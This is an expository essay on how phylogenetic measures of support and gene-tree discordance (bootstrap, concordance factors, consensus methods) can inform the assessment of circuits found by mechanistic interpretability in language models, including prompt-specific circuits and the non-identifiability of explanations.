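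Theliklihood that a highly supported edge is real also depends on the size of the network. Suppose a method gives high support to every real edge and to 1% of the others. In a small network with 50 real edges out of 500, that adds about five false edges, so 92% of the highly supported edges are real. In GPT-2 small, with 200 real edges out of 32,491, it adds about 323, so only 38% are real, even though the method is equally accurate in both networks. A rule calibrated on small planted networks could therefore fail in larger ones for the same reason as the 70% bootstrap rule, which Hillis and Bull established only for the conditions they simulated.

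Planted circuits are more dependable for showing that a method is biased. If zeroing gives full support to false edges in a simple network built to have a clean answer, there is little reason to trust it in a messier one. Researchers could also adapt the test with rival trees to compare two circuits proposed for the same behaviour. They could plant each circuit in a separate set of networks, matching the real network's size and architecture as closely as they can, and run the same discovery method on both sets. If the method often reports the first circuit in networks that contain the second, then finding the first in the real network is weak evidence for it, even if its edges have high inclusion frequencies.

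## One uncertain structure or several true ones

Genes in the same species can have different histories, and a neural network may handle different prompts by different mechanisms. Disagreement in the data is therefore sometimes real, but biologists who write a bootstrap percentage or a posterior probability beside a branch usually assume that there is one true tree and treat the disagreement as noise.

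### Why genes disagree with the species tree

Suppose species A and B split recently, and their common ancestor had split from C's lineage earlier. If we trace one gene back in time from A and from B, the two lines of descent eventually merge in a single ancestral copy. If they merge in the population ancestral to A and B, the gene's tree matches the species tree. But if that population was large or didn't last long, the two lines may still be separate when they reach the older population that also contains C's line. Any two of the three lines are then equally likely to merge first, so the gene's tree differs from the species tree two times out of three. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting.

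Let *T* be the time between the two splits, measured in generations and divided by twice the effective population size (for species with two copies of each gene). The two lines are still separate at the older split with probability $e^{-T}$, so the chance that a gene's tree matches the species tree is

$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}e^{-T}$$

With an effective population of 10,000 and 2,000 generations between the splits, *T* is 0.1. About 40% of gene trees then match the species tree, and 30% match each of the other two possible trees. Suppose a biologist takes the most common gene tree as the estimate and bootstraps the genes. In a typical sample of 100 genes, the true pairing gets about 80% support. With 1,000 genes, its support is over 99.9%, although only 40% of genes agree with it.

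### Concordance factors

Minh, Hahn and Lanfear (2020) implemented two measures of this second number in *New Methods to Calculate Concordance Factors for Phylogenomic Datasets*. Both start from the four groups of taxa around an internal branch. A gene tree is "decisive" for the branch if it includes at least one taxon from each group, and concordant if it also contains the branch. The gene concordance factor (gCF) is the share of decisive gene trees that are concordant.

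For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 gene trees lack one of the four groups, and 270 of the other 900 contain the branch. The gCF is then 270/900, or 30%. Of the remaining 630 trees, 200 might have one rival arrangement of the four groups and 190 the other. The last 240 have neither, because at least one of the four groups isn't a clade in them.

The site concordance factor (sCF) applies the same idea to single sites. The program picks one taxon from each group and keeps the sites where two of the four taxa have one letter and two have another. It calculates the share of those sites that support the branch, then averages this share over many random picks. In the six-site ape alignment, three of the four qualifying sites support pairing human with chimpanzee, so the sCF is 75%. The bootstrap support was about 85%. With ten times as many sites in the same proportions, the bootstrap support would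 rise above 99.9% while the sCF would stay at 75%.

When Minh and colleagues increased the number of genes from 10 to 200 in ten real data sets, bootstrap percentages climbed towards 100%, whereas concordance factors barely moved after about 30 genes because they reflect how much genes or sites vary, not sampling error. In a tree of 43 lizards and their relatives built from 3,220 stretches of DNA, every branch but one had 100% bootstrap support, but the lowest gene concordance factor was 4.5%.

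In *Phylotranscriptomics Reveals Discordance in the Phylogeny of Hawaiian Drosophila and Scaptomyza*, Church and Extavour (2022) report all three numbers for fruit flies, using 10,949 genes.

| Branch | Bootstrap | gCF | sCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniting all Hawaiian *Drosophila* | 100% | 91.2% | 72.1% |
| Uniting all of them except the picture-wing flies and close relatives | 100% | 19.3% | 32.2% |

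The bootstrap values do not show that these branches differ. For the second, fewer than a fifth of the decisive gene trees contain the branch, and the sCF is slightly below the 33% expected if sites supported the three arrangements at random. Church and Extavour attribute the disagreement to real variation among genes, which is plausible because the lineages split in quick succession. Removing badly aligned sequences hardly changed the numbers.

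However, when they tested how strongly each gene favoured one arrangement of four taxa over the others, most comparisons were uninformative. A low gCF can mean that genes have different histories or that they are too short to show any history clearly. The sCF avoids inferring a tree for each gene, but *Updated site concordance factors minimize effects of homoplasy and taxon sampling* points out that repeated changes at a site can lower it even when there is no real discordance. An sCF below 33% means that another arrangement would be more parsimonious, so the second branch deserves more suspicion than its bootstrap support suggests.

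The frequencies of the two less common trees are also informative, because incomplete lineage sorting alone should make them equal. *Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* reports shares of 39%, 36% and 25% for the three possible trees of three mouse subspecies. If those estimates are right, something besides incomplete lineage sorting, such as interbreeding, probably contributed to the 36%.

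### Which consensus of gene trees finds the species tree

Biologists can use consensus methods to try to recover the species tree from many gene trees. In *Properties of Consensus Methods for Inferring Species Trees from Gene Trees*, Degnan, DeGiorgio and colleagues (2009) worked out what each method returns as the number of genes grows without limit. They assumed that every gene tree is correct, that genes are independent, and that incomplete lineage sorting is the only source of disagreement.

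Strict consensus fails completely because every possible gene tree eventually turns up, and no clade is in all of them. The table shows their results for majority-rule and greedy consensus on four taxa. In the species tree, A pairs with B, then C joins them, then D. Branch lengths are in the same units as *T*, with the older internal branch listed first.

| Branch lengths | Genes with AB | Genes with ABC | Genes with CD | Majority-rule tree | Greedy tree |
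|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 54.1% | 53.0% | 12.8% | Correct | Correct |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 47.3% | 37.3% | 17.2% | Unresolved | Correct |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% | Unresolved | Correct |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 27.5% | 20.1% | 21.2% | Unresolved | Wrong |

Majority-rule consensus never converges on a false clade, but when branches are short, adding genes makes it more likely to return no clades. More data will not resolve the resulting polytomy, even though the lineages split one at a time and every gene tree is fully resolved.

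Greedy consensus always gives a resolved tree, but in the last row it gives the wrong one. It accepts the group AB first and then CD, which is slightly more common than ABC. When branches are very short, all four lines of descent usually reach the oldest population without merging, and then merge at random. A tree that pairs A with B and C with D can arise in two ways, because either pair can merge first, while the species tree can arise in only one. Adding more genes therefore makes greedy consensus more likely to give the wrong tree.

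A third method, R* consensus, avoids both problems by looking at three taxa at a time. It finds the most common of the three possible pairings in each set, then builds the most resolved tree that fits those pairings. Degnan and colleagues proved that it converges on the species tree, because the true pairing of any three taxa is always the most common one. In the last row of the table, AB is the closest pair among A, B and C in 36.6% of genes, compared with 31.7% for each of the other two pairs. Detecting such a small difference takes many genes. When both branches have length 0.1 and there are 11 or fewer genes, the most likely R* result is a tree with no clades.

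These guarantees depend on a model of how gene trees differ from the species tree. Nobody has a comparable model of how the circuit for one prompt differs from the circuit for a task, and the task may not have a single circuit.

### Circuits that cluster by prompt

Researchers can test whether a network uses one mechanism or several by extracting a circuit for every prompt and checking whether the circuits form groups. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each attention head, their method traces which earlier components made it attend to a particular word, and through which signal (a direction in the residual stream). They then clustered the circuits by pairwise Jaccard distance.

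In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to the order of the names. One group came from prompts that name the recipient first, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other from prompts that name the recipient second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits split into more, smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders, which earlier studies had not distinguished.

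The same attention head moves the recipient's name to the output in both of GPT-2's groups, but it receives very different signals. When the recipient is named second, four earlier heads mark her name as the second item in a pair. That cue can't work when she is named first, and the circuit uses more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues warn that the descriptions of these signals are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the clustering doesn't depend on the descriptions. Listing only the circuit's heads would miss the difference in signals, and averaging over both name orders would blur it.

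### Different circuits that do the same job

Separate groups of circuits don't always mean separate mechanisms. In the copying experiment described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were and extracted three circuits for each word set in each model. In every model, circuits from the same word set overlapped more than circuits from different sets. The gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.01 to 0.03, but it was statistically reliable. From this result alone, a researcher could have reported special circuitry for rare words.

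They then ran each circuit on the other word sets. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the words used to find them and 86% to 95% on the others. They also replaced the network's activity at the final position with its activity from a prompt in another word set. The network then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same set. When they extracted circuits repeatedly from one word set, they also got quite different circuits that worked equally well on one another's prompts.

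Some of the evidence is less clear. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rarer-word circuits being larger, and the pattern mostly reversed in their verb-agreement task.

They also report that edges specific to one word set, meaning edges found for only that set, help 81% to 97% as much on other sets as on their own. But the gains they report equal the gap between the shared core and the full circuit, so they seem to have added every edge outside the core, not just the set-specific ones. The 81% to 97% figure is better read as describing whole circuits.

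A finding of no difference is only convincing if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on two rules, and the first word of the prompt determined which applied. One rule required copying a word from the prompt, and the other required recalling an answer from a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

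These results are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues, because changing the order of two names changes which cues identify the right answer, while changing how common the words are does not. In addition, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge as a whole, so they could not have detected one edge carrying different signals on different prompts. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one name order works on the other.

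### A concordance score for prompts

Researchers could report a version of the concordance factor for each edge. What follows is a proposal. A prompt is decisive if the network performs the task correctly on it and fails on its corrupted partner. It is concordant with an edge *e* if patching that edge reduces the measured quantity by at least a stated amount. The score is then

$$C(e)=\frac{\text{decisive prompts concordant with } e}{\text{decisive prompts}}$$

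With a minimum effect of 0.10, the invented verb-agreement scores from the opening section give a concordance of 3/3 for head A, 2/3 each for heads B and C, and 0/3 for block D. The calculation uses only the single-prompt scores that an analyst would already have stored for the bootstrap.

The next table compares the two measures for three invented edges. The selection rule includes an edge if its average effect is at least 0.035, and the prompts are independent draws.

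| Effect of the edge | Average effect | Bootstrap, 100 prompts | Bootstrap, 1,000 prompts | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 on every prompt | 0.12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 on 60% of prompts, otherwise none | 0.12 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 on 10% of prompts, otherwise none | 0.05 | 88% | over 99.9% | 10% |

With 1,000 prompts, all three edges look equally well supported by the bootstrap. But disabling the third edge would prevent the behaviour on at most a tenth of prompts.

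Low bootstrap support is a reason to collect more prompts, but low concordance isn't, because more prompts would only measure the 10% more precisely. Low concordance is a finding about how the network works, just as a gCF of 40% can be a finding about how a group of species evolved. Concordance also depends on the mix of prompts, so it is best reported for each template as well as overall.

As with genes, a low score could instead mean that the measurements are noisy. To check, the analyst can pair each prompt with several different corrupted prompts. If the edge matters only on certain prompts, those prompts should be concordant each time, whereas with noise the concordant prompts would vary. Noise can also sometimes make an irrelevant edge look concordant, and the analyst can estimate how often by patching in activity from a prompt with the same answer. For verb agreement, patching activity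 from "The cup on the table" into "The book on the table" should make no difference. Backup components are harder to deal with, because an edge that the network uses may show no effect if another component takes over when the edge is patched.

Single-edge scores also can't show which edges appear together. Two edges with 50% concordance might always appear on the same prompts, or never. The analyst therefore needs to cluster the prompts, as Franco and colleagues did, extract a circuit for each cluster, and run each circuit on the other clusters' prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. If the circuits fail on one another's prompts, that is good evidence of more than one mechanism.

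### When several explanations fit the same data

Concordance concerns disagreement between prompts, but several explanations can also fit every prompt perfectly. This problem is called non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

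They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to label its neurons with logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. This gave 45,543 labellings in total, or about 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out the algorithms' intermediate steps. A set of neurons counted as a perfect match only if it responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

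Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least that many, because each of these circuits can be joined to the intact earlier layers.

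The totals exaggerate how different the explanations are, because independent choices multiply. Six neurons with three acceptable labels each would give 729 labellings, many of them nearly the same. There are also only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit can easily be perfect. The basic result still stands, since two different algorithms for XOR passed the same strict test in the same network.

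The bootstrap can't detect this problem. A program that always returns the first perfect circuit it finds would return the same circuit from every resample that includes all four input combinations. Every edge in that circuit would then get 100% support, even though the choice of circuit was arbitrary.

### Replies to the identifiability result

Biologists have long known a simple case of non-identifiability. Under ordinary parsimony, a tree needs the same number of changes wherever its root goes. The unrooted ape tree has five branches, so it has five possible rooted versions, and they would score the same however many sites were compared. Biologists either report the unrooted tree, which all five share, or use outside evidence to place the root. The first two replies to Méloux and colleagues resemble these two approaches.

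One reply is that rival explanations may be the same at a higher level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two models, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. They then check how often a model's internal activity is more like its own variants' than the other model's. The score is 0 if this is always the case, and 1 if it is the case only half the time, which means the two models can't be told apart.

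They tried this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, each using one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting models averaged 0.01 with counting models. For indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

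The method is promising for comparing models, but it doesn't eliminate rival explanations of a single network. In the language models, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit. If those studies had found only one of several valid circuits, some of the altered components might matter. There is also a limit to how abstract the description can be. "Either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different ways of computing XOR. We can treat them as the same only by saying that the network computes XOR, which is the behaviour we wanted to explain.

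The second reply is that more interventions can separate the rivals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that recovering hidden causes and their structure typically requires observations under several interventions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recommend more targeted interventions when a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. When the data contain too little information, they recommend restricting which explanations are allowed.

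In the earlier example, any one of heads A, B and C can perform the task. Removing one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three destroys the behaviour. These interventions support a single explanation, "A or B or C", in place of three rival circuits. Testing every combination becomes difficult as the number of heads grows, because three heads have seven combinations and twenty have over a million.

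Interventions also rest on assumptions. *Position* (2026), which audits published interpretability studies, lists several behind patching, including that the chosen components account for every causal route and that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. Researchers rarely state either. And the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed every intervention on the steps they described, so any further test would have to involve the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out.

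The last reply is to accept several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which rest on different quantities and make the same predictions. If a circuit is only a tool for predicting or changing a network's behaviour, any circuit that does so reliably is good enough. This is reasonable as long as the researcher claims nothing more, but it doesn't justify saying that the network uses *these* edges. It is hardest to accept when the explanation is an official record. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines what happens when a company files an explanation with a regulator. A company with many valid circuits to choose from could file the one that looks best.

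### Showing the conflict

Biologists can also avoid choosing a single tree. A phylogenetic network draws conflicting splits as boxes instead of single branches, which shows both the conflict and its size. For the six-site ape alignment, the network would have one box, three units long in the direction that separates human and chimpanzee from the other two, and one unit long in the direction that separates human and gorilla from the other two. Biologists can also show a set of trees. Church and Extavour calculated the concordance factors for all 105 arrangements of the five main groups of flies. The most likely tree did not have the highest average concordance. Most of the trees with the highest average paired the picture-wing group with a species that the most likely tree placed elsewhere.

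A set of circuits could be as informative as a set of gene trees, but the analyst needs to separate two cases, which is usually unnecessary for gene trees. If a network uses different circuits on different prompts, the analyst should report the share of prompts each circuit handles. If the circuits are interchangeable on the same prompts, shares would be meaningless. An edge in 60 of the 85 perfect XOR circuits does not have 71% support, for the same reason that a clade in 27 of 30 equally parsimonious trees does not have 90% support. The analyst should list interchangeable circuits as alternatives and report which interventions failed to distinguish them.
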